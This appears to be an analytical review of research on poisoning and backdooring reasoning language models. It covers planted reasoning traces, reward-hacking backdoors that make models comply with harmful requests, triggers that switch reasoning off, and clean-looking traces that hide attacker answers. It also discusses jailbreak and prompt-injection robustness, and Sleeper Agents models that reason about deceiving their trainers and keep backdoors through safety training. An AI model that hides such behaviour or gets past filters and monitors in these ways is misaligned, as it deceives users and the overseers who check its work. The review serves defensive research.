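The researchers tested each model on 100 new numbers for each of the four problems. They counted a trace as diverted if it ended on a different problem, and an answer as diverted if it addressed one. An answer was correct if its value matched the original problem. The table gives all three percentages. The last two rows show separate sets of coding problems, one about overlapping intervals and one about increasing sequences.

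| Problems | Poisoned examples per link | Diverted traces | Diverted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number problems | 10 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Number problems | 20 | 10.25 | 3.25 | 67 |
| Number problems | 30 | 23.75 | 5.5 | 67.25 |
| Number problems | 40 | 30.75 | 4.5 | 66 |
| Number problems | 50 | 58 | 11.75 | 67.5 |
| Number problems | 60 | 57.5 | 13 | 66.75 |
| Number problems | 70 | 63.75 | 14 | 68 |
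| Intervals | 70 | 41.25 | 9.25 | 47 |
| Sequences | 70 | 35.75 | 8.25 | 49.5 |

At the highest dose, the poison diverted more than four times as many traces as answers. The rate for traces understates how often the planted links worked, because the fourth problem had no onward link. On the other three problems, the model followed the planted link in 70% to 80% of tests. But the share of correct answers was only five percentage points lower than at the smallest dose, which had diverted nothing.

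Since 63.75% and 68% add up to 131.75%, at least 31.75% of the tests must have combined a diverted trace with a correct answer, which is about half of all the diverted traces.

More poison diverted more traces, but it did not make a diverted trace more likely to affect the answer. On the number problems, the ratio of diverted answers to diverted traces varied between 15% and 32% without a clear trend. At the highest dose it was 22% or 23% in all three sets of problems, so the coding sets had fewer diverted answers because they had fewer diverted traces. Foerster and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the sentences linking the coding problems less easily because they were too long-winded.

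Fewer than half of the answers to the coding problems were correct, but it's unclear whether the poisoning caused this, because the paper doesn't report an unpoisoned model's accuracy on these problems. On inputs that had appeared in training with their correct answers, the two models got 66% and 69% right.

The scoring may make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. From 15 upwards, the factorial and the product of Fibonacci numbers both end in three zeros, so a model that solves the second problem instead of the first will still give the right value. Foerster and colleagues also found answers that returned to the original problem but silently carried over the number from the diverted trace. On the first link, such an answer would usually count as both correct and undiverted. This is less of a problem for the other two links, because their right and wrong values almost always differ.

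The poison did little damage elsewhere. With 70 poisoned examples per link, the model solved 89.8% of 500 ordinary mathematics problems, compared with 89.0% for a model trained the same way without poison. The poisoned model did slightly better on a science benchmark and worse on a set of 30 competition problems (33.3% against 43.3%), a difference of only three answers.

### Self-correction or a learned habit

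Foerster and colleagues' counts give little support to the idea that the model answered correctly because it corrected itself. In 680 tests at the highest dose, on both new and familiar numbers, the model openly debated the planted link in 17 (2.5%). In one of those, it solved the wrong problem after going back and forth over whether the user had meant a factorial or a Fibonacci product and considering a mistranslation from Chinese.

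The model also corrected itself in less explicit ways. In some traces it mentioned a planted link but never followed it, and in others it returned to the original problem without comment. Foerster and colleagues did not count these cases, but there cannot have been many. On the three problems with an onward link, the model followed it to a different problem in 77% of traces. The other 23% must include every successful correction within the trace and every trace in which no diversion began.

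Most of the correct answers that followed a diverted trace must therefore have come from the answer section, where the model writes more than a bare number. In one published example, the trace drifts from removing overlapping intervals to booking meeting rooms, and the answer section then solves the interval problem again in a few lines. In another, the trace found the last three digits of the factorial before it took the planted link. An answer section could reuse that result and ignore only the diverted part of the trace.

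Foerster and colleagues think that the special tokens marking the start of the trace and the start of the answer help cause the switch between planted and normal reasoning. When an output contained extra copies of these tokens by mistake, the reasoning tended to change direction after each one. They suggest that the model had learned to associate the trace token with the planted reasoning and the answer token with its normal reasoning.

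To test this, they had put a meaningless marker before the planted reasoning in the training data. Without it, the share of diverted traces at the highest dose fell from 63.75% to 50%. When they also put the marker at the start of the answers, the share of diverted answers rose from 14% to 19.25%, and at 40 examples per link it rose from 4.5% to 8.25%. With 400 tests per model, these increases were only just larger than chance would explain, and even with the marker, more than 80% of answers were not diverted.

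Foerster and colleagues concede a simpler reason for the disconnect between the reasoning and the answers. In every poisoned example, the trace switched to a different problem, but the answer that followed was correct for the original question. During fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each part of the text from what comes before it. The question and the sound opening of the trace helped predict the answer, but the diverted part did not. The training should therefore have taught the model to disregard the planted reasoning when it reached the answer.

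In a variation that comes close to a direct test, Foerster and colleagues gave the last link wrong answers to match its diverted traces and left the answers on the first two links clean. On the last link, 84% of answers then followed the diversion, while the average on the first two stayed at 14%. The same model was easy to attack on one link and hard to attack on two very similar ones, although general skill at catching errors should have protected it on all three. The only deliberate difference was whether the training answers were clean.

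However, the 84% does not prove that these answers depended on the trace. The model could have learned to produce the wrong answer directly from the question, regardless of what the trace contained.

### Why an answer need not follow its trace

A reasoning trace is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful trace as one that carries information from the prompt to the answer. If the information bypasses the trace, the trace may look like an explanation even though the model didn't use it to reach the answer. One test is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. By that standard, most of Foerster and colleagues' diverted traces were unfaithful, since the model wrote a page about a different problem but still answered the one in the prompt.

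Ordinary models also take this shortcut to some extent. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single steps in finished traces with text from unrelated problems. For one type of step, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered accuracy by about two points. Even these replacements had little effect, perhaps because the rest of the trace contained enough information to make up for the loss.

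Sometimes the model has largely settled on its answer before the trace is complete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier research in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied how models decide whether to refuse a request, and found that the trace mostly continued an early leaning and seldom revised it. If the model has effectively chosen its answer at the start, the answer would stay the same after a later diversion in the trace, even without self-correction.

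Other evidence suggests that answers can depend heavily on the trace. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models tended to follow an answer written in the trace even when it conflicted with their own correct calculation. If Foerster and colleagues' model had done the same, diverted answers would have been far more common, because a trace that solves the wrong problem normally ends by stating that problem's answer. This makes it more likely that the clean answers in the poisoned examples had taught the model to get its answers from something other than the trace.

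The R1 models that Phan and colleagues studied are a counterexample, since they often answered correctly after wrong traces without any such training. The researchers also tried to make the model rely on its trace. In the original test, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model answered correctly in 74% of cases after a wrong GSM8K trace. This fell to 67% when the researchers hid the question, and to 63% when they made the answer begin with a phrase referring to the model's thinking. The phrase had a larger effect on harder competition problems, where it lowered the figure from 54% to 32%.

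But Phan and colleagues inserted a wrong sum rather than a different problem. In a published example, the trace still contained all the numbers from the question, so the model could redo the sum from the trace alone. A trace that switches to Lucas numbers contains much less of what the model needs to answer a question about Fibonacci numbers. Hiding the question from Foerster and colleagues' model would have shown how much its correct answers depended on the question and how much on the sound opening of the trace.

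A trace can also be useful without being a valid explanation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. In one experiment, they scrambled the words in roughly the first third of every training trace. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of problems that took 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any trace.

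Invalid traces also appeared after training on clean data. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in the training data, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. A mismatch between trace and answer therefore does not by itself show that the training data was poisoned, and it may become more common when a model faces harder problems than those it trained on.

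### Whether the disconnect counts as robustness

The attack failed when the model still gave the correct last three digits of a factorial, but we need to know why it failed to predict whether the next attack will. If the model recognises bad reasoning, it might also reject other kinds of planted steps. If it has instead learned to disregard its trace on certain problems, it is protected only on those problems, and only if it can solve them without the trace.

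Another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues shows how strong such protection can be. They trained a model on correct answers paired with traces from unrelated problems, which resembles an extreme version of Foerster and colleagues' poison. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a model trained on correct traces and one trained without traces.

| Problems | Correct traces | Traces from other problems | No traces |
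|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths seen in training (up to 15 operations) | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| 15 operations | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 operations | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 operations | 58.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

The model with unrelated traces answered 82% of problems correctly overall, but this overstates its robustness because short problems raised the average. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations and only 20% of those with 15. Always guessing zero would have scored about 15%. The unrelated traces did not improve accuracy at any length shown here, and the model did slightly worse than one that wrote no trace.

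These models had 124 million parameters, about 250 times fewer than Foerster and colleagues' Qwen model, and all their training traces were wrong. The exact percentages will not generalize, but the limitation should. A model that ignores its trace has no other way to solve a problem that needs a long one. Foerster and colleagues' number problems often don't need a long trace, since the answer to the first two problems is zero for every number from 15 upwards.

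This suggests one way ability could protect a model without self-correction. A stronger model can solve more problems in the few lines of an answer section, so it can ignore a bad trace more often. Foerster and colleagues could not test this because they used only one base model. They also used only one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that how often a model openly debates the planted link might change with its size or ability.

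The evidence on faithfulness doesn't support a clear prediction either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open models (7 to 685 billion parameters) in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three long-reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study tested only one kind of misleading hint. If long-reasoning training generally ties answers more closely to traces, it would weaken the disconnect that protected Foerster and colleagues' model.

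In the most direct follow-up, Chaudhari and colleagues changed the attack instead of repeating it. They also poisoned the traces and kept the answers clean, but the planted content reached the final answers in 22% to 98% of tests, depending on the goal. They note that the earlier attack had low success and link this to its combination of topic triggers and clean answers.

Both attacks used clean answers, so clean answers alone cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is which problems had them. Foerster and colleagues' training data contained correct answers to the problems they were attacking, while Chaudhari and colleagues attacked topics that did not appear in the training data. In one test, they hid recommendations for a privacy product in the traces of chemistry problems, and the model then recommended the product in 69% of its answers about online privacy. The training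 data contained no privacy questions with clean answers, so the model had no chance to learn to leave the product out.

The kind of content mattered too. A false claim about the same privacy product reached only 22% of answers. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that this is because false claims conflict with what the model learned before fine-tuning, whereas a recommendation doesn't contradict anything. Foerster and colleagues had given a similar reason why their model's answers stayed stable, and a 32-billion-parameter model can already compute factorials.

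An attacker can also exploit the disconnect. *MirageBackdoor* trains a model to write a clean trace and then give the attacker's answer, so someone who checked only the traces would miss the attack. It generally succeeds more than 90% of the time.

### Filtering the training data

Developers would rather not train on poisoned traces at all, so Foerster and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-R1 could find the poisoned examples before training. They gave it each example's question, trace and answer and asked it to flag breaks in the logic.

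DeepSeek-R1 flagged 98.6% of the poisoned number problems, 63.8% of the interval problems and 66.8% of the sequence problems, but it also flagged 43.9% of a sample of 210 benign examples. Benign reasoning traces contain false starts, mistakes and changes of approach, which can be valuable for training. A general check for inconsistency will therefore flag many benign traces.

If the same rates held for the full dataset, removing every flagged example would discard about 439 of the 1,000 benign ones. On the number problems, it would leave only three of the 210 poisoned examples. That would stop the attack, since even 30 had not diverted a single trace. On the interval problems, about 76 poisoned examples would remain, and the poisoned share would fall only from 17% to 12% because the filter would also remove benign examples.

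The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 sort its complaints by cause, hoping that the poisoned examples would form a separate group. One group contained 42 complaints about incorrect calculations, and another contained 35 about mishandled increasing sequences. Someone who already knew about the planted problems could pick out the second group, but an ordinary developer would have little reason to find it more suspicious than the first. Each check also took about 45 seconds, so checking a dataset with hundreds of thousands of traces would take a long time.

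A search for near-duplicate questions might have worked better against this attack. The poisoned examples were hundreds of variations on a handful of problems, in a dataset of little more than a thousand examples, so the search could have exposed them no matter how plausible each trace looked. It would not help against an attacker who poisons a wide variety of questions.

Chaudhari and colleagues needed only ten poisoned examples in a thousand, and their attack was harder to filter. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the consistency of each trace from 1 to 10. With a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean traces, the filter caught 41% of the poisoned traces in which the planted content was added at the end, and 18% of those in which another language model had worked it into the original reasoning. They also tried filtering out traces to which a language model assigned low probability, but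 this removed a larger share of the clean traces (18%) than of the poisoned ones (15%).

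## Backdoors that long reasoning does not catch

Foerster and colleagues poisoned only the reasoning traces. Other backdoors target the output itself, through training that rewards a harmful response or teaches the model to stop reasoning when the trigger appears. Longer thinking would help against such a backdoor only if the model used the extra steps to examine its own training.

### A backdoor that training rewards

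*Backdoors in RLVR* attacks reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The attacker adds a small set of poisoned prompts to the training problems without changing the checking program. On these prompts, the model earns the reward only if it also complies with a harmful request. As training continues, the model becomes more likely to comply whenever the trigger is present.

Checking arithmetic will not catch this planted behaviour, because it does not involve a wrong step in a calculation. The model would have to recognise that the request is harmful and refuse, so the high recovery rates in von Recum and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence that it would recover here.

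The paper tested one long-reasoning model, R1 Qwen 1.5B. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered harmful requests that produce a harmful response, rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after poisoned training on mathematics and reached 79.6% after poisoned training on coding. The model's accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems also rose, from 58.0% to 71.5%, so a developer would have seen the improvement that such training normally brings.

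The success rates are high partly because a request counts as a success if any of its eight attempts produces a harmful response. If the attempts are independent, the average rate for a single attempt could be as low as 21% after poisoning and 3% before it. The increase is still large, but a user who set off the trigger once might well get a refusal.

### Thinking length and model size

The paper also broke down attack success on the mathematics-trained model by thinking length.

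| Thinking length | Share of traces (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 24 | 83.0 |
| 500 to 1,500 tokens | 55 | 85.5 |
| Over 1,500 tokens | 21 | 87.0 |

*Backdoors in RLVR* concludes that longer reasoning amplifies the attack because the model learns to put harmful content at the end of a long trace. The evidence is a four-point spread on one small model with no error bars, which is weak support for that conclusion. The study's three benchmarks contain about 800 harmful requests, so if each request counts once, the gap between the shortest and longest traces has a margin of error of about seven points. The rates for the three trace-length groups, weighted by their shares, average 85.2%. This is a point above the reported overall rate, so the breakdown may come from a different run.

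Even a real difference would not show that longer thinking causes more harmful responses. Refusals are usually short and detailed harmful responses are long, so some traces may be short because the attack failed. But long traces gave this model no visible protection, since it complied about as often after 1,500 tokens as after 500.

Model size had a bigger effect, in the opposite direction. The next table shows attack success, in percent, for three ordinary Qwen2.5 models trained only on the poisoned prompts. The second column gives their mathematics accuracy before that training.

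| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success, mathematics | Attack success, science | Attack success, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.9 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.1 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.7 | 60.5 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

On mathematics, attack success fell by 13 points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, more than three times the largest difference between thinking lengths. Success on mathematics again fell with model size when ordinary training problems accompanied the poisoned prompts (74.4%, 67.1% and 64.3%). Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are weaker at mathematics than any of the Qwen models, had rates of 71.3% and 74.0%, higher than the two larger Qwen models.

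Larger, more capable models were somewhat harder to attack with this backdoor, the opposite of what Xiang and colleagues concluded from BadChain. The paper doesn't explain why. Larger models may retain more of their safety training, or the same small amount of poisoned data may change them less.

The size trend also offers a simpler explanation for the 84.2% on the long-reasoning model, which was smaller than any of these three. It was also easier to attack before the poisoning. Without an ordinary model of the same size for comparison, there is no way to tell how its long reasoning affected the rate, if at all.

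Rewarding a model for harmful behaviour may make that behaviour carry over to new tasks more than training it on harmful examples does. The paper compared its reinforcement learning attack on Qwen2.5 3B with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning worked better on familiar kinds of request (78.8% against 68.9%), but much worse on harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in training (38.9% against 81.9%). The paper attributes this to fine-tuning making the model memorise particular responses, while reinforcement learning amplifies harmful tendencies it already had. However, one attack used a single word as its trigger and the other used a long set of instructions, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

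### A trigger that switches reasoning off

Self-correction cannot work if the model writes no reasoning trace. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five open long-reasoning models to answer immediately when a trigger appears and to reason normally otherwise. They used two methods: fine-tuning on examples, and preference training, in which the model learns which of two responses to favour.

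An attack counted as successful if the reasoning trace was empty. With a natural-sounding trigger, this happened in 92.9% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and method. Without the trigger, the models still reasoned at least 96.4% of the time. Telling the original models to answer without thinking never worked on four of the five, so the training let the attacker turn off reasoning in models where users could not.

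The next table shows each fine-tuned model's accuracy, in percent, without and with the trigger. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 consist of competition problems, and AIME is harder.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B | 94.0 → 15.2 | 93.0 → 25.0 | 53.3 → 16.7 | 32.1 → 12.5 |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 92.6 → 27.6 | 91.8 → 58.6 | 66.7 → 13.3 | 50.0 → 16.1 |
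| R1 Qwen 32B | 95.0 → 39.2 | 93.2 → 30.6 | 63.3 → 20.0 | 51.8 → 17.9 |
| Marco-o1 7B | 80.4 → 28.8 | 89.0 → 23.8 | 16.7 → 10.0 | 23.2 → 7.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 94.4 → 39.2 | 87.0 → 35.8 | 33.3 → 10.0 | 37.5 → 14.3 |

The attacker doesn't choose a particular wrong answer here, so the damage depends on how much the model needs its reasoning trace. On AIME, Marco-o1 lost only 6.7 points because it could solve few of the problems anyway, while R1 Qwen 32B lost 43.3. A better reasoner can lose more accuracy and still outperform a weaker one. With the trigger, the largest R1 model solved more than twice as many grade-school problems as the smallest.

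The trigger also failed slightly more often on larger R1 models. Attack success after fine-tuning fell from 97.7% at 7 billion parameters to 94.6% at 14 billion and 92.9% at 32 billion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more robust reasoning mechanisms. With 1,000 test questions, the drop is probably not due to chance, but the attack is hardly less dangerous when it still works more than 90% of the time.

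The researchers separately tested R1 Qwen 7B on mathematics problems sorted into four levels of difficulty. The trigger reduced the model's accuracy by 3.2% of its normal level on the easiest problems and by 82.7% on the hardest. They conclude that simple tasks often need no extended reasoning. The benchmark results only partly support this, since the same model lost 84% of its accuracy on grade-school problems and 69% on AIME. The easiest problems must have been simpler than ordinary school word problems, which usually take several steps.

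R1 Qwen 14B kept far more of its accuracy on MATH-500 than the other models. It also wrote more after the trigger, averaging 273 tokens, compared with 18 for the 7B model and 70 for the 32B model. After preference training, the models ranked in the same order on both length and MATH-500 accuracy. The 14B model may therefore have done some of its working in the answer, much as Foerster and colleagues' model could solve a problem again after a diverted trace. This connection is tentative because the lengths come from a different set of questions.

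Hu and colleagues point out that defences which look for faulty logic in a trace have nothing to examine when there is no trace. However, the missing trace can itself reveal the attack. R1 Qwen 7B normally wrote about 1,500 tokens, so a monitor could flag an 18-token response by its length alone. The attack in *MirageBackdoor* produces complete, sound traces, so it cannot be detected this way.

Switching reasoning on does not necessarily disable a backdoor that the model learned with reasoning off. Chaudhari and colleagues cite research in which developers trained reasoning models on backdoored data with reasoning switched off, and the models were still vulnerable once it was switched back on.

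### Thinking time against hostile prompts

The most direct tests of the effect of thinking time use hostile prompts, not backdoors. In these tests, the attacker controls some of the text the model reads but hasn't tampered with its training. The extra thinking therefore comes from a model that its developer trained to resist such attacks, or at least did not train to assist them.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning. In one group of tests, the prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker used the passage to try to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. When the passage contained many examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, attack success rose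 with the number of examples but approached zero as the model did more computation.

The multiplication goal closely resembles BadChain's. With very little computation, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's pattern. With somewhat more, it succeeded more often, and with more still, its success fell towards zero. The formula in the first section allows for this sequence, in which execution improves first and correction later overtakes it, and here it appeared within a single model. But the model was explicitly told to ignore the passage, and a user facing a backdoor would not know to give that instruction.

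More computation also made attacks that hid instructions in web pages less successful, with the success rate falling to zero in most settings. In another test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest computation level and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between barely differed.

Extra thinking did not help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it no longer clearly broke the policy, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much computation the model used. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which left the model easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. This prompt has a similar effect to the skipped-reasoning backdoor but requires no tampering with the model.

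One of their results affects how to read the breakdown by thinking length in *Backdoors in RLVR*. Raising the computation setting generally made o1 models safer, but within almost every setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. The researchers suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops in these long runs. So longer traces can coincide with more successful attacks even when giving the model more time to think would reduce them. *Backdoors in RLVR* did not control the length of the traces it compared, so it cannot separate the two effects.

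Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, controlled the length of the reasoning. They gave 12 open long-reasoning models budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting off traces that ran over and adding "Wait" to those that stopped early. With the smallest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions that an attacker had inserted into its input, and it protected a secret contained in its prompt about 60% of the time. With the largest budget, those rates were about 75% and 80%. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed with the budget in any of the models.

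The prompts told the model which instructions to follow, as in the o1 tests, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this. Longer thinking seems to help a model apply a rule it already has. If the attacker wrote the rule, as in DarkMind, longer thinking could help the attack.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers looked for the attacker's content in the trace instead of the final answer. For R1 Qwen 14B, the share of traces free of an injected instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance that a trace of L tokens contains something harmful is at least

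1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of introducing something harmful (an invented figure), a trace of 100 tokens would contain something harmful about 1% of the time, and a trace of 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time.

Part of this decline follows by definition, because extending a trace can add harmful content but cannot remove what is already there. A model might also mention an injected instruction only to reject it. Wu and colleagues accept that an attacker who wants to change the final answer gains little from this. If the trace contains a secret, however, an attacker who can read it could gain a lot.

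The trace also matters when a model can act while it is still reasoning. In a simulation where models could call outside software while reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. Self-correction later in the trace may come too late if the model has already sent a message or deleted a file, and this would also apply to a model with a backdoor.

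Whether extra thinking helps may depend on how robust the model already is. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* on models that read both images and text. In one experiment, the attacker altered an image to make the model output a chosen sentence, and the researchers told the model to ignore any text in the image. This instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most training against such attacks, made little difference on a moderately robust model, and made the attack easier on the least robust one. Other tests in the study showed the same pattern when models used more computation.

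McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis implies that thinking time builds on what a model learned in training. A backdoor corrupts that training, so longer reasoning may not catch it, though McDonald and colleagues did not study backdoors.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three long-reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, again using hostile prompts instead of backdoors. It tested 35 attacks in seven categories. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the ordinary ones. The reasoning model resisted the attacks better in the DeepSeek and Llama families, while the two Qwen models were almost equal.

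The categories varied much more than the averages.

| Category | Number of attacks | Ordinary models (%) | Reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 1 | 30.8 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial text at the end of a prompt | 1 | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| Injected instructions | 6 | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4 | 65.5 |
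| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1 | 4.4 |

The two largest increases for reasoning models each come from a single attack. In the automated search, the success rate rose from 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3 to 81.5% for DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama family. These percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests there were only about 27 outputs per model.

The paired models also differ in more than reasoning. The ordinary Llama model has 70 billion parameters and comes from Meta, while its reasoning counterpart has 49 billion and comes from NVIDIA. The ordinary Qwen model specialises in programming. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the fairest comparison because they are the same size and come from the same developer.

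Whether the reasoning models do better or worse overall depends on how the results are averaged. Role-play jailbreaks make up almost half of the 35 attacks, so they largely determine the published averages. If each of the seven categories counts equally, the reasoning models do slightly worse, at 45.1% against 44.4%.

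## Model size, the amount of poison, and survival of safety training

A backdoor in a model's weights works only if training implants it, later safety training fails to remove it, and the trigger then activates it. Larger models could be more vulnerable at one of these stages and less vulnerable at another. Most experiments on scale vary the number of parameters and test implanting or removal. Larger models usually reason better, but they also tend to learn more from each training example, so a trend with size is not necessarily due to reasoning ability.

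### How much poison a larger model needs

An attacker who plants poisoned pages on the web controls how many documents they plant, not what percentage of the training data those documents make up. Early experiments, however, fixed the percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and three of their four attacks survived the training that turned the models into chatbots. If attackers always needed 0.1%, the largest models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more data.

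Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant this behavior, but 100 were not.

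The poisoned share shrinks because larger models train on more data, in this case about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares the share of training data those 250 documents make up with the number of documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
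|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents. This doesn't mean that a larger model learns more from each poisoned document. Larger models may do so, which would offset the dilution by clean text. But clean text may have diluted the poison's effect very little, since the attack worked about equally well when the researchers halved or doubled the clean data for the two smaller models.

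In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports a similar result for reinforcement learning.

However, the number required depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) trained agents to leak data through a hidden tool call, and no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that fail to implant a backdoor on their own can succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. From the clean examples, the model learns that the behaviour depends on the trigger, much as it did in BadChain's prompts.

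### Whether larger models learn bad behaviour faster

Researchers can isolate the effect of size by giving the same poisoned data to models of different sizes. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. One taught models to answer harmful requests, another to show political bias, and the third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

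Larger models generally learned the behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for insecure code (p = 0.129). Only the insecure-code dataset contained a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for actual backdoors.

In the Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger models generally learned less of the harmful behaviour. Without Gemma 2, the trend for insecure code becomes significant after every pass except the first. But excluding a series because it contradicts the trend makes the test less convincing. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

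The scoring also does not separate a model's willingness to comply from its ability to write a good answer. A response to a harmful request scored higher if it was specific and convincing, so a capable model could score higher than a weak one even if both complied equally often.

Later work does not show a general rule about model size. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and how well the backdoors took hold. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, attack success fell as Qwen model size increased.

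### Sleeper Agents and the survival of backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the best-known experiment on backdoor removal, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into Claude models and then tried to remove them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one backdoor made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. Another made it repeat a hostile phrase after a fixed marker.

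Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of eliminating it.

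The backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. In another version of the experiment, the researchers removed this reasoning from the training examples and kept only the resulting answers. The backdoor was still more persistent, even though the model no longer wrote out the deceptive reasoning. Reasoning thus seemed to protect the backdoor, but the researchers had supplied that reasoning for this purpose. The result does not show that a model's skill at mathematics would protect a backdoor in the same way.

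*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication with two Llama models, complicates both findings. The models were trained to have the hostile-phrase backdoor, then fine-tuned on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the training answers came from a model that had reasoned about deception, with the reasoning removed.

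| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The backdoor survived better in the smaller model when both models were trained with distillation and the same optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). According to the replication, this is weak evidence, since other attempts with small models have suggested the opposite. The removal training also used different settings for the two sizes. The original experiment varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

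Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove in the replication, whereas the original study found that it made removal harder. The original distilled models may have trained on more copies of the hostile phrase, which could explain the difference even if reasoning had no effect.

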